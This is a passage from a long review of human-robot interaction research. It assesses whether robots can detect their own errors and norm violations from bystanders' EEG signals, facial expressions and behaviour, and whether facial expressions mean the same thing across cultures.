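The N400 was a poor guide to what people thought of the behaviour, though. It was no larger for strong violations than for moderate ones, and people who rated the violations as more serious did not have larger responses. The researchers also divided participants by variants of a gene that affects dopamine, a chemical involved in processing rewards. In the 150 Japanese participants without the variants of interest, the average difference in the N400 between violations and normal behaviour was almost exactly zero. Yet these people rated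 strong violations at 3.51 out of 4, so they knew the behaviour was wrong. The comparison between genetic groups needs repeating, since only 28 Japanese participants had the variants, but it is hard to treat the N400 as a sign of disapproval if so many people can disapprove without it.

Where the N400 does appear, it may reflect surprise rather than disapproval. Singing in a hospital breaks a norm, but it is also unusual, and Salvador and colleagues describe the N400 as a marker of violated expectations. A better test would separate what people do from what they should do, for example by including behaviour that is unusual but harmless, such as wearing a top hat on a bus, and behaviour that is common but frowned upon, such as talking loudly on the phone there. If the top hat produced the larger N400, a robot that learned from this response would learn what is unusual rather than what is wrong.

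People's circumstances also seem to affect how strongly their brains respond to norm violations. *Residential Mobility Decreases Neural Responses to Social Norm Violation* (2019) reports weaker responses in a condition that involved moving home often than in one that involved staying put. A weak response could therefore mean either that the norm is absent or that the person is less sensitive to its violation.

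The error-related potential is no more specific. Ehrlich and Cheng interpret it as the product of a general process for monitoring errors, largely independent of the situation. If they are right, it should follow many kinds of mistake, which would help a robot that can't predict how it will go wrong. But the robot couldn't tell a breach of etiquette from a wrong turn by the response alone.

Ehrlich and Cheng left open whether people would produce the response when a robot did the right thing at an inappropriate moment, or when people disagreed about whether it had done wrong. These cases matter most for norms. In a follow-up study, they used the response to adapt a robot's gaze to what its human partner expected, which is closer to social behaviour. Kim, Maurus and colleagues studied mismatches between what a simulated robot said it would do and where it then pointed. Such a contradiction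 is confusing but not necessarily rude. To test for a response to rudeness, researchers would need a robot that does what it announced and what its partner expected, but in a way that people consider improper.

EEG also has practical drawbacks. Ehrlich and Cheng describe the equipment as cumbersome, expensive and sensitive, and a session with Baxter took about an hour and a half, including fitting the cap. Passers-by will not wear an EEG cap, and some jurisdictions have begun to regulate neural data. But error-related potentials can remain stable for up to 600 days in the same person doing the same task, so a regular user might not need to recalibrate the decoder every time.

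Ehrlich and Cheng propose a more modest use that avoids some of these problems. Designers could record EEG from volunteers interacting with a robot to find out which of its actions seem wrong, without stopping to ask after each one. A hospital could try this with a few nurses before putting a delivery robot on a ward. The decoder would pick out moments for the nurses to review afterwards, and they could say whether the robot had been rude, made a mistake or just startled them.

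## How reliably bystanders' reactions reveal a robot's error

Cameras, unlike EEG caps, can record the reactions of passers-by. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings that could teach a robot to recognise these reactions. Participants at home watched 46 short videos from the internet while their webcams filmed their faces. Forty of the videos showed a person or a machine failing at something, and six showed a task going well.

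The researchers recruited 109 people but kept only 54, who supplied 2,452 recordings. They excluded the others for watching too few videos or for problems such as bad lighting. A robot in a corridor could not exclude people for such reasons. Even among the 54 people kept, some never reacted, and some laughed at failures that worried others.

They then trained BADNet, a small neural network that judges one video frame at a time. They tried three ways of labelling the frames. The results depended heavily on whose faces were in the test.

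| How the researchers labelled frames | Precision, same people in training and test | Score on new people (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| By eye: is the viewer visibly reacting? | 96% | No better than guessing |
| By video: six failures against six successes | 95% | 64% |
| By time: before or after the failure | 90% | No better than guessing |

The paper's headline figure, a precision above 90%, comes from the middle column. A person's clothes, background and posture barely change during a short video, so the network could have done well by recognising the video. Suppose someone leaned on one hand throughout a video of a successful task. If some frames from that video were in the training data with the label "no failure", the network could label the rest correctly without learning anything about reactions.

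For the last column, the researchers held out four people from training, one at a time, and tested on each. The first method's failure is the most discouraging, because the network only had to tell whether a face was reacting, whatever the cause. But it had at most 11 other people to learn from. The second method did better, but everyone had watched the same 12 videos, and screen light on their faces may have helped the network tell the videos apart.

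In all three methods, the ground truth was either a failure on the screen or a visible reaction. The dataset also includes viewers' ratings of whether each task had succeeded and whether events had unfolded as expected, but BADNet's labels weren't based on them.

### From short clips to whole conversations

ERR@HRI is a series of competitions in which research teams build error detectors from the same recordings. The 2024 edition used sessions with a robotic well-being coach and included a label for users' awkwardness. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the next edition, which used 101 sessions with 42 users, totaling nearly 16 hours. The users talked to a social robot or a voice assistant, both built on large language models, in tasks such as planning a day trip or debating capital punishment.

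Two annotators marked 414 moments when the robot departed from its designed behaviour, such as by interrupting the user or failing to answer. They also marked 224 moments when the user cut in to correct the robot. Users did not react to every error, which explains part of the gap. The second count can also include moments when the robot behaved as designed, for example if a user talks over a long answer to object to it.

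The gap also depended on the task. In debates with the social robot, the annotators counted 85 errors by design and 82 corrections by users. In a desert survival exercise with the same robot, the counts were 73 and 29. People may interrupt more when they are arguing, whether or not the robot has done anything wrong.

A correction is closer to a sanction than a planned fault is, because the user openly objects to what the robot is doing. But a correction is deliberate, so using corrections as the label leaves out anyone who disliked the robot's behaviour and kept quiet.

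The organisers built a baseline detector for each label for the teams to beat. Each detector used 581 measurements of the user's face, head and voice and of the conversation, and judged three seconds at a time. On pre-cut clips, the organisers checked whether it classified each three-second window correctly. In continuous detection, they counted how many errors it caught and how often it raised a false alarm. The table shows the results of both tests for five users who were not in the training data. The number of errors and the share of correct alarms are calculated from the figures that Cao and colleagues report.

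| | Robot departs from its design | User cuts in to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pre-cut clips | 83% | 97% |
| F1 on pre-cut clips | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Errors caught in continuous detection | 34 of 86 | 9 of 31 |
| False alarms | 163 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 17% | 8% |
| F1 in continuous detection | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Errors appeared in about 11% of the windows for the first label and 3% for the second, so a detector that never reported an error would have been right about 89% and 97% of the time. The F1 scores for clips appear to be averages of two scores, one for windows with errors and one for windows without. On that measure, that same detector would score about 0.47 and 0.49.

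Continuous detection is closer to what a robot needs, but most of its alarms were false. The test sessions probably lasted about three hours in total, so the first detector raised a false alarm nearly once a minute. Its 17% precision happens to match that of the invented corridor example, but errors were several times as common here as violations were there, so each alarm was much weaker evidence.

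The scoring was also generous. An alarm counted as correct if any part of it fell within an error or within a second of either end, and the average error or reaction in the first task lasted about 12 seconds. The organisers also adjusted the detectors' thresholds after seeing their results on the test data. The data included the words of the conversation as well as the user's reactions, so if the robot read out an error message, a detector could have learned to recognise the message.

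Nine teams registered for the competition, and two submitted models that beat the baselines. Cao and colleagues do not say by how much, so the published results don't show whether people would tolerate the best model in use.

### Home video and faces before the outcome

The third ERR@HRI challenge took place in Naples on 5 October 2026. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks, both based on raw webcam video instead of measurements extracted from it. One used recordings of 45 people from the BAD dataset. The task was to classify, from the viewer's face alone, whether the video they were watching showed a failure or a success.

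The organisers' baseline, a version of BADNet, did little better than guessing on nine new people, with an accuracy of 50.4% when failures and successes counted equally. Its F1 was 0.89 for failures and 0.11 for successes. About 87% of the test clips showed failures, so a program that labelled every clip a failure would have scored 0.93 for failures and 0 for successes.

The baseline's timing also suggests that it was mostly doing just that. On clips that showed a failure, it first reported one after 8.8% of the clip on average. That is less than a second and a half into a typical recording, before most viewers would have seen anything go wrong.

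The other task used the Bad Idea dataset, for which 29 people watched 30 videos that stopped just before the outcome. A webcam filmed them as they predicted whether each video would end well or badly. A detector that worked on this task would be especially useful because a robot could stop before doing harm. Each person's prediction served as the ground truth, regardless of the actual outcome. That label is closer to a person's judgement of the robot's conduct than a planned fault is, but expecting a cup to fall is still different from thinking it wrong to move the cup.

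The baseline for this task reached an AUC of 0.564 on six new people, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC (the area under a curve that plots recall against false alarms) is the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The clips were about two seconds long, so they gave the model little information. Participants also knew they would have to make a prediction, and their faces may have shown concentration as much as worry.

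Three of the nine teams that signed up submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline in at least one task. Parreira and colleagues do not report the teams' scores. They also invited teams to train a model on one dataset and test it on the other, but report no results. Such a test would show whether the faces people make before a failure resemble those they make afterwards.

Kontogiorgos and colleagues (2021) compared reactions to robots' conversational mistakes in two datasets. According to Bremers and colleagues' summary, the study's models were up to 77% accurate but hard to transfer to new contexts.

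### A robot that checks its suspicions

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if each one does little harm. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that asked people about its suspected errors. They trained its detector on facial action units recorded from other people during an assembly task. If more than half of the last four seconds looked like a reaction to an error, the system checked whether the arm was moving or had moved within the past three seconds. If so, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?"

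The movement check helps with part of the attribution problem, because the robot ignores frowns that appear when it has been standing still. Asking the person helps with much of the rest. If the person says all is well, the system also becomes less sensitive for a while.

Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used one that waited for people to report its errors. They assembled a bench and then packed a box. The robot that asked questions caught every error people noticed, but this includes errors they reported aloud. The researchers count an error as implicitly detected if the robot asked about it first, after a facial expression or a vague remark such as "you missed it". Such errors made up 38.5% of the errors in assembly and 53.8% in packing. Facial expressions alone accounted for about 23% and 46%.

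In assembly, the system took an average of 9.0 seconds to detect an error, compared with 11.2 seconds for the robot that waited. In packing, the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds. But implicit detection in packing took 5.4 seconds, longer than the 4.0 seconds people using the same robot took to report errors aloud, though the difference was not statistically reliable. The robot's questions may have encouraged people to speak up sooner.

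The researchers do not say how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong. Participants seemed to like the questions, and one said the robot appeared to ask only when it was unsure. But they were working with the robot, so they had a reason to answer. A person in a corridor might find it odd for a passing robot to stop and ask if everything was all right, and would have little reason to do more than say yes and walk on.

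### A coffee robot in a hallway

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. Forty-nine people bought drinks from it in 39 visits, some alone and some in groups. The robot made 43 planned and unplanned errors, such as brewing without a coffee capsule, and people reacted to 42 of them.

The annotators knew when each error occurred and counted almost any response, so their results may only look like a much better basis for detection than the competition results. The table shows how often people behaved in the same ways when nothing went wrong.

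| Behaviour | During an error (share of 43 errors) | Outside errors (share of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Shaking the head | 9% | 3% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because a visit lasted more than five minutes on average and gave people more time to smile than an error did. Even so, smiles and glances away were clearly weak evidence of whether the robot had made a mistake. Grimaces were much better evidence but occurred during only about a fifth of the errors.

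Timing was another difficulty because reactions began 18.8 seconds on average after an observer could first have noticed the error, and the delay varied widely. A program like EMPATHIC's, which looks at the few seconds after an event, would miss slow reactions or attribute them to a later action. People were also filming the robot, looking at their phones and talking to passers-by.

Groups produced more informative speech than people on their own, but also more irrelevant speech. Groups said something informative about 96% of the errors they saw, while people alone did so for 15%. Groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes from people alone. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a reaction that several people share, but they also saw one person's reaction set off others, so shared reactions are not always independent.

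The most distinctive response to an error was to help. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a laboratory, where 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot that sometimes dropped or failed to grasp its pieces. The players' responses included repairing the situation, encouraging the robot and patiently watching it. A detector that looked only for displeasure would miss many of these responses.

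### When the robot fails again

A robot that misses people's reaction to one failure may have another chance when it fails again. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* describes how people first look confused and change how they speak to the robot, and later show frustration, for example by pursing their lips. Parreira, Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, have since repeated an earlier experiment on successive failures, this time with children, whose reactions had received little attention.

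The coffee robot's customers also became more explicit when one error led to another. One person said "Oh no" when the robot dropped a capsule, then explained, as it carried on, why it wouldn't be able to brew anything. Of 22 errors that the robot did not immediately correct, 14 drew further reactions, which were more explicit in nine cases.

But people can also lose interest. Thirteen visits had more than one error. People stepped in to help during nine of them, spoke negatively about the robot in seven, and looked at their phones, read or walked away in six. A robot might therefore get its clearest feedback after the second or third failure and none after the fourth. It could mistake resignation for approval if it only looked for growing frustration.

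Earlier failures also change what a reaction means. Three of the seven people who came back reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong. One gave it a thumbs up, and another remarked that it had worked this time. They were surprised by good behaviour, but a detector trained on first encounters might have reported an error.

### What to expect from a stranger

The webcam viewers in BAD had nothing at stake, and the coffee drinkers were already interested in the robot. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) studied people in conversation with a robot and asked them directly whether it had done something wrong. Forty people each had six conversations in which Furhat, a robot with a projected face, explained recipes. Its script sometimes had it interrupt, give too much or too little information, or say something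 irrelevant. After replying to each remark, people pressed a button to say whether it had been a mistake or inappropriate to the conversation.

People's button presses are a better ground truth than the robot's script because they record what the person thought. They also come closer to identifying broken norms, though people used the same button for rudeness and for confusion. People marked 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges.

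The researchers trained several models to predict the button presses from people's faces. The best reached an AUC of 0.48 on new people, slightly worse than guessing. To check that the method could work, they tried it on 139 short clips from the internet, some with obvious expressions of confusion, and the AUC rose to 0.78. The system could recognise confusion when people showed it clearly, so the conversations probably contained few clear expressions. The way the program selected moments to analyse may also have contributed to the poor result. It chose the three with the most facial movement, and in a check, this found only 61% of the moments marked by hand.

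People did no better, even though they saw the exchanges in full. Seventeen raters watched 20 silent clips, six of which contained a mistake according to the button. They were right 56% of the time on average, less than the 70% they would have scored by always answering "no mistake". Their answers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The experiment may have made visible reactions less likely, because people had a button for complaints, probably expected mistakes and suffered no consequences from them, and the robot never responded to their expressions. Someone waiting for coffee from a robot has more reason to lean in or exclaim, but someone passing a delivery robot in a corridor has little to gain from reacting visibly.

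A robot that relies on strangers' faces would therefore probably do little better than guessing. The best result above for new faces on home video was BADNet's 64%, from four people. If BADNet was equally good at recognising failures and successes, it would be about 1.8 times as likely to detect a failure after a real one as after a success. In the invented corridor, such a detection would raise the probability of a violation from 2% to about 3%, even if people reacted to broken norms as they do to failures.

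Bremers and colleagues suggest that a robot may need a training period with each new person. This might work for a nurse who meets the same robot every day, but a visitor will probably leave the ward before the training ends.

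## Telling a robot's rudeness from its malfunctions

A robot that notices a bad reaction still has to find out what kind of mistake caused it. If it dropped a cup, it needs a better grip, but if it carried the cup between two people who were talking, it should have taken another route. Researchers at the University of Salzburg looked for differences in how people react to these two kinds of mistake.

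*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) examined 201 videos from five earlier experiments. The robots served drinks, assembled wooden toys with a partner, asked pedestrians in Munich for directions or learned a task from a human teacher. The researchers counted 427 social norm violations and 151 technical failures by the robots, none of them planned.

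The researchers defined a norm violation as a robot departing from the steps people expect in an interaction or giving the wrong social signals. For example, one robot asked for directions again after it had acknowledged the answer. A typical technical failure was a robot dropping an object it had picked up. The repeated question probably had a technical cause too, but the researchers classified errors by how they would look to the participant. Their two coders still sometimes disagreed about whether there was an error at all. When a robot said it had not understood, the coder with the more technical outlook tended to see a speech recognition failure, while the other could see an ordinary request to repeat.

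The definition also covers behaviour that few people would call rude. Asking the same question twice is odd, but a pedestrian may not think the robot did anything it shouldn't have.

The table shows how often, on average, participants gave each signal during an error. It lists the main signals for which the difference was statistically significant.

| Signal | Norm violation | Technical failure |
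|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Laugh | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Look at the experimenter | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Look at the robot's head | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Say something to move the task along | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Repeat it | 0.36 | 0.26 |

People talked more during norm violations largely because they had to. When the robot mishears an order and asks for it again, the customer repeats it whether or not they disapprove. Grimaces, the recorded signal closest to disapproval, did not differ significantly between norm violations and technical failures.

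Laughter distinguished norm violations from malfunctions better than smiling did. About 74% of the errors were norm violations, but judging by the averages in the table, only about 46% of laughs and 65% of smiles came during one. After hearing a laugh, a robot that had made an error could therefore no longer assume that it had probably broken a norm.

These differences may also have come from the settings. The errors were accidental, so one robot may have broken more norms while another dropped more objects. A difference between a bar and a workshop could then be mistaken for a difference between rudeness and malfunction.

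The same problem affects a result about audiences. Participants laughed 0.22 times per error when they could see an experimenter and 0.01 times when they could not. They also smiled, nodded and talked more when the experimenter was visible. But the experimenter was always out of sight in the toy-assembly study, where people worked alone with the robot, and always in view in the bar study, where many came in groups. Groups laughed 0.30 times per error and single users 0.05 times. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that people do not see the robot as a partner that can interpret such signals. If so, robots may have to learn mostly from reactions that people direct at each other.

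People's reactions to an error can depend on what they believe about it, as happened with one man at the bar. He had already ordered, and the robot kept asking his companion for an order it could not understand. The man smiled, sometimes laughed, and looked back and forth between them. Then the experimenter announced a system error. The robot went on asking, but the man stopped smiling and watched the experimenter. The researchers describe this as a change from a norm violation to a technical failure, although only the man's explanation for the robot's behavior had changed. His smiling changed in the opposite direction from the averages in the table.

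In a second analysis of the same videos, the Salzburg group found that participants gave a social signal in only 49.3% of error situations, and gave more signals during norm violations than during technical failures. This is close to the invented corridor example, where people react visibly to half of the violations. But the group counts smiles, glances and remarks as social signals, so visible disapproval must have been rarer.

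### Planned rudeness and planned faults

Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017), in *To err is robot*, had a NAO robot make errors on purpose. A hidden researcher controlled the robot as it interviewed people and then gave them LEGO tasks. It made no errors with 24 people and eight with each of 21 others. Four were norm violations: it interrupted an answer, twice stayed silent for 15 seconds, and ordered the person to throw three blocks on the floor. The other four were technical failures: it stopped in the middle of a word, twice got stuck repeating itself, and failed to grasp a board.

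Some of these labels are debatable. A robot that falls silent for 15 seconds may seem rude, or it may seem to have crashed. Tabatabaei and colleagues used a 15-second freeze as a robot failure in their tangram study. In 10 of the 38 silences that Mirnig and colleagues had on video, participants did not notice an error.

Mirnig and colleagues had usable video of 19 of the people who met the faulty robot. These people reacted to 122 of 152 errors (80%), far more than in the earlier videos. The researchers suspect that after seeing a few errors, people came to expect more and reacted more readily.

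The earlier differences largely disappeared or reversed. Participants smiled or laughed 29 times during norm violations and 30 times during technical failures. They shifted their gaze 26 times during norm violations and 43 times during failures, whereas participants in the earlier videos had looked at the robot and at objects more during norm violations. They made facial expressions other than smiles 6 times during norm violations and 17 times during failures.

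The researchers suggest that the failures were more obvious this time because people were holding out the board when the robot failed to grasp it. People gave 2.63 signals on average after that failed grasp but only 0.95 when the robot stopped mid-word, although both were technical failures. With only four errors of each kind, the totals depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

The order to throw blocks on the floor was probably the clearest breach of manners, yet it drew only 1.16 signals on average. Seventeen people threw the blocks, two bent down and placed them on the floor, and nobody refused. A robot that took obedience as approval would have wrongly concluded that its request was proper.

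### Why people smile at errors

Participants liked the faulty robot more than the faultless one, rating it 4.30 out of 5 compared with 3.93. Mirnig and colleagues link this to the pratfall effect, in which a person can become more attractive by making a mistake. The evidence is modest, because likability was one of three ratings they compared and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.044). Everyone who met the faulty robot saw both kinds of error, so it is unclear whether people liked its rudeness, its malfunctions or both.

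People may smile at a robot's mistakes because they are amused, but Giuliani and colleagues favour frustration as the explanation. They cite an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which 90% of people smiled while filling in a web form designed to frustrate them. However, Giuliani and colleagues had no reports of how their own participants felt.

Mirnig and colleagues asked people what they thought of the mistakes. Ten answered positively, with words such as "funny" and "friendly", and seven negatively, with words such as "unpleasant" and "confusing". Both explanations are probably right for some people, but a robot can't tell from a smile alone which one applies.

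### Detectors for the two kinds of error

*Head and Shoulders* (Trung, Giuliani and colleagues, 2017) tried to detect errors from people's movements instead of their expressions. A depth camera tracked people's heads and shoulders as they dealt with a robot set up to make both kinds of error. The researchers trained three classifiers on 237,998 frames, 16.5% of which showed an error. One of them, k-nearest-neighbour, gives each new frame the label of the most similar frames in its training data.

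This classifier and a second, which learned explicit rules, were right more than 90% of the time on people who were also in the training data, though a program that never reported an error would have been right 83.5% of the time. Both did poorly on new people. The third classifier, Naive Bayes, did best on new people. It applies Bayes' rule as if the measurements were independent of one another.

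All three had the most trouble with norm violations. Janssens and colleagues point out that some participants did not perceive the planned norm violations as errors. This may be part of the reason, since a detector can't find a reaction in people who weren't bothered.

Trung and colleagues' results led to a proposal to first decide whether there was an error, then decide which kind. Loureiro (2021), in *Detecting Interaction Failures through Emotional Feedback and Robot Context*, built such a system for Vizzy, a wheeled humanoid robot, using recordings of 24 people playing a block-building game with it. The robot was kind and helpful to 13 of them. With the other 11, it was both rude and clumsy. It knocked down what they had built, blamed them for it and said things like "you can get it right, but you annoy me by being so slow".

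For every frame of video, OpenFace measured the direction of the person's head and gaze and the strength of their facial action units. A simple formula turned the action units into emotion labels. Happiness, for example, was the average of two units:

happiness = (AU6 + AU12) / 2

AU6 raises the cheeks and AU12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. The program calculated a similar average for anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, and chose the highest. If none was high enough, it labelled the face neutral.

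A random forest then used these measurements to predict whether the person was reacting to an error. Its inputs also included whether Vizzy was speaking or moving its arm, the robot's last action and the time since that action. If it predicted an error, a second random forest labelled it a norm violation, a technical failure or both.

Loureiro first tested the detector with only the head, gaze and face measurements, on data in which half of the frames showed errors. It was right about 98% of the time when frames from the same videos were in both the training and test data. This test had the same weakness as BADNet's, since most of the test frames were near copies of frames in the training data. On people who were not in the training data, accuracy fell to between 72% and 75%. Tuning and the extra information raised it to about 80%.

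The emotion labels contributed very little. Over 250 test runs, they raised the detector's average accuracy from 79.8% to 80.0%. They lowered the accuracy of the second step from 75.5% to 74.7%. Happiness was much more common during errors than at other times, which helps explain why the labels helped a little with detection. But people looked happy or surprised both when Vizzy insulted them and when it wrecked their work, so the labels could not separate the two.

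Information about Vizzy's own actions helped much more in the second step, identifying the kind of error. Adding it to the data on head, gaze and face raised accuracy from 62% to 75%.

### What the robot's actions gave away

This improvement is weaker evidence about people's reactions than it seems. Most of Vizzy's rude acts were things it said, while most of its technical failures involved its arm. Loureiro also labelled each error by what the robot had done. A program that knew whether Vizzy had just spoken or moved could therefore guess many of the labels without using people's reactions.

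In Loureiro's comparison, the second step was right 70% of the time with no information about the person, and 77% of the time when the person's head, gaze and face were added. When Loureiro added recordings from a second camera, on a laptop beside the robot, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

Even those seven points may not reflect a difference between rudeness and malfunction. People probably look at a robot's face when it talks and at its arm or the falling blocks when it moves, so their gaze could help the program tell speech from movement, whatever they thought of the robot's behavior.

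A delivery robot that rolls between two people who are talking breaks a norm by moving. A system with Vizzy's training would have learned to associate movement with technical failure, so it might send the robot for repairs.

A second problem is that a single annotator labelled the errors by people's visible reactions, marking each error as starting when the person reacted and ending when the reaction faded. If someone took an insult without showing anything, that moment was labelled as error-free. The test therefore left out errors that drew no visible reaction, which made up about half of the errors in the Salzburg videos. The published accuracy measures how well the system recognises reactions that a human observer has already spotted.

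One recording shows how uncertain these labels were. Vizzy was grumpy through most of the session, but the annotator saw no reaction early on and marked no error there. The detector reported one just after Vizzy had bluntly corrected the player's mistake, and a second look showed that the player had reacted. Loureiro had not considered the correction rude, but accepted that some people might. The test counted the detection as a false alarm, although the detector may have found a norm violation that the labels had missed.

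Another of Loureiro's experiments is more useful for learning norms, because a robot will often have to recognise how people react when it breaks a rule for the first time. Loureiro removed all norm violations from the detector's training data and then tested it on data that included them. It was still right about 74% of the time. When Loureiro removed the technical failures instead, the detector did much worse, which Loureiro attributes to people reacting more intensely and distinctively to those failures. The first result gives some hope that designers could train a detector on technical failures, such as dropped objects, and use it to find norm violations, although the test data also contained technical failures, which the detector had been trained on.

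Loureiro also tried a program that learns only what normal behaviour looks like and reports anything unusual, much as Aronson and Admoni had proposed for gaze. It performed better than the random forest when technical failures were missing from the training data. But it was less accurate overall, at about 75% compared with 80%, and gave more false alarms in sessions where nothing had gone wrong.

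### Later studies and a better test

Later studies have solved parts of this problem. Janssens and colleagues, whose model did no better than guessing, used only spoken errors, so a program could not get the answer by checking whether the robot had talked or moved. Their participants' button presses also recorded mistakes that drew no visible reaction. But the researchers did not try to distinguish rudeness from malfunction.

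Zhou and colleagues' pedestrian ratings did not depend on visible reactions either, but the researchers did not compare improper driving with driving errors that had technical causes. Stiber and colleagues avoided Vizzy's labelling problem by identifying the coffee robot's errors from what the robot did, but all of those errors were technical. Detecting errors from the reactions of new people also remains difficult. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) reconstructed facial expressions from a neck-worn camera, and their error detector still did especially well on people it had trained on.

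A better experiment would have a robot be rude in both speech and movement, and malfunction in both. The rude actions might be insulting someone and pushing past a person in a doorway, and the malfunctions might be stuttering and jerking its arm because of a faulty motor. After every action, including those without errors, participants would say whether it was rude, a malfunction, both or neither. If each kind of error occurred equally often in speech and movement, knowing only whether the robot had spoken or moved would not help a program tell rudeness from malfunction. The program would have to use people's reactions or the details of what the robot did.

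A robot in use could also check its own records. If its sensors show that a cup slipped from its gripper just before someone grimaced, the slip is a likely explanation. If they show no fault, the person is more likely objecting to the robot's behavior. But even when the records show a fault, the robot may also have broken a norm. When a technical problem stopped the robot bartender from understanding an order, customers saw a barman who kept asking the same question.

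## Whether a frown means the same thing everywhere

Programs that learn from faces usually treat a grimace as meaning the same thing whoever makes it. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether that is true. They have mostly studied anger, disgust and four other emotions, not disapproval itself. But anger is similar enough to disapproval that a robot that misreads angry faces in a new country will probably misread disapproving ones too.

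### Matching faces with words

The American psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues showed people in several countries photographs of posed faces and asked them to choose the matching emotion from a list. Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen (1969) found that people in both literate and preliterate societies chose the predicted emotion, though agreement was higher in the literate ones. According to Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, 50% to 82% of people matched the scowl with anger, depending on the group; guessing among six words would give 17%. Carroll Izard ran similar studies independently. Ekman (1993) writes that people still agreed on most emotions when they used their own words.

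Critics object that the tasks gave people too much help. Ekman and Friesen tested the Fore people of Papua New Guinea by reading out a short story and asking which photograph fitted it. The story for anger stated that the person was angry. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, rate agreement among people in urban societies as moderate to strong when they choose an emotion from a list, but weak to moderate when they name it themselves.

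Ekman also tested whether Americans could read Fore expressions. He asked Fore people to show how their faces would look in each story, and 34 American students judged videos of nine of them. The students identified 73% of the happy faces and 51% of the angry ones, but only 18% of the fearful ones, about what they would get by guessing.

Researchers then published no such studies of small-scale societies for more than 30 years. Gendron and colleagues count five more societies studied since 2008, and these studies found less agreement than the earlier ones. In one study described in Penn State's *Anger*, 18% to 26% of Mwani children in Mozambique picked the scowl as the angry face. In another, Americans grouped photographs of scowls together, while Himba people in Namibia sometimes grouped them with neutral or pouting faces.

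### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) and colleagues at Google studied faces in everyday life instead of posed photographs, using 6 million online videos from 144 countries. One neural network labelled the expressions, and another identified the situation, such as a wedding or a practical joke. The researchers measured how strongly each expression went with each situation in 12 world regions, then compared the regions.

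About 70% of the associations between facial expressions and situations were shared across regions. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, add that neighbouring regions were generally more alike. The network that identified the situation in each video might have used people's faces to do so, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 3 million of the videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify the situation. The results were similar but slightly weaker.

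The labels are a bigger problem. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the first network learned from 186,744 short clips that English-speaking raters in India had labelled. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review, points out that the raters all came from one region and chose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The network then applied their interpretation to expressions worldwide.

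Alan Cowen replies that the study doesn't claim to identify feelings. He accepts that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. The 70% therefore measures how similarly expressions and situations go together across cultures, not how often a frown means disapproval. People also choose which videos to upload, and they probably post more videos of fireworks than of colleagues quietly annoyed by a machine.

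### The faces people expect

In *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (2012), Rachael Jack and colleagues used a computer to generate faces with random combinations of movements. The animations lasted 1.25 seconds and drew on 42 facial action units, according to *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*. Fifteen white Westerners and 15 recent arrivals from East Asia each judged 4,800 faces, HuffPost reports. They chose one of six emotions and rated its intensity, or answered "don't know". The researchers could then use the movements that led someone to answer "anger" to reconstruct the angry face that person expected to see.

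The Western participants expected a distinct set of facial movements for each emotion, while the sets the East Asian participants expected overlapped. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* also reports that the mouth and lower face carried more information for the Western group, and the eyes and upper face more for the East Asian group. A writer for Discover accepted that there were some surprising cultural differences but called the researchers' rhetoric overblown.

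Thirty people is a small sample for a claim about two large parts of the world, and the study measured what people expect to see rather than how their faces move. Some of the overlap between emotions may not matter much to a robot. Barrett and colleagues describe a later study in which Jack's group found four patterns common to observers in Britain and China. One combined a wrinkled nose with tightened eyelids, and people in both countries associated it with both anger and disgust. A robot looking for disapproval could use that pattern without knowing which of the two emotions it showed.

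### How often angry people scowl

A robot that reads faces depends on the expressions people actually make. Barrett and colleagues report an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across emotions. In a later essay for Scientific American, Barrett put the figure for anger at about 35%, counting partial scowls.

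People also scowl for other reasons. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* (2025) lists confusion, concentration, doubt, pain, physical effort and even triumph among the states in which people lower their brows. But most studies don't report how often people make the predicted face when they don't feel the emotion, and a robot needs that number to judge how reliably a scowl signals that emotion.

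Suppose every norm violation made someone angry and angry people scowled 35% of the time. In the invented corridor, 2% of moments contain a violation. If people also scowled in 5% of the other moments, a scowl would raise the probability of a violation from 2% to about 13%. If they scowled in 20% of the other moments, a scowl would raise it to only about 3%.

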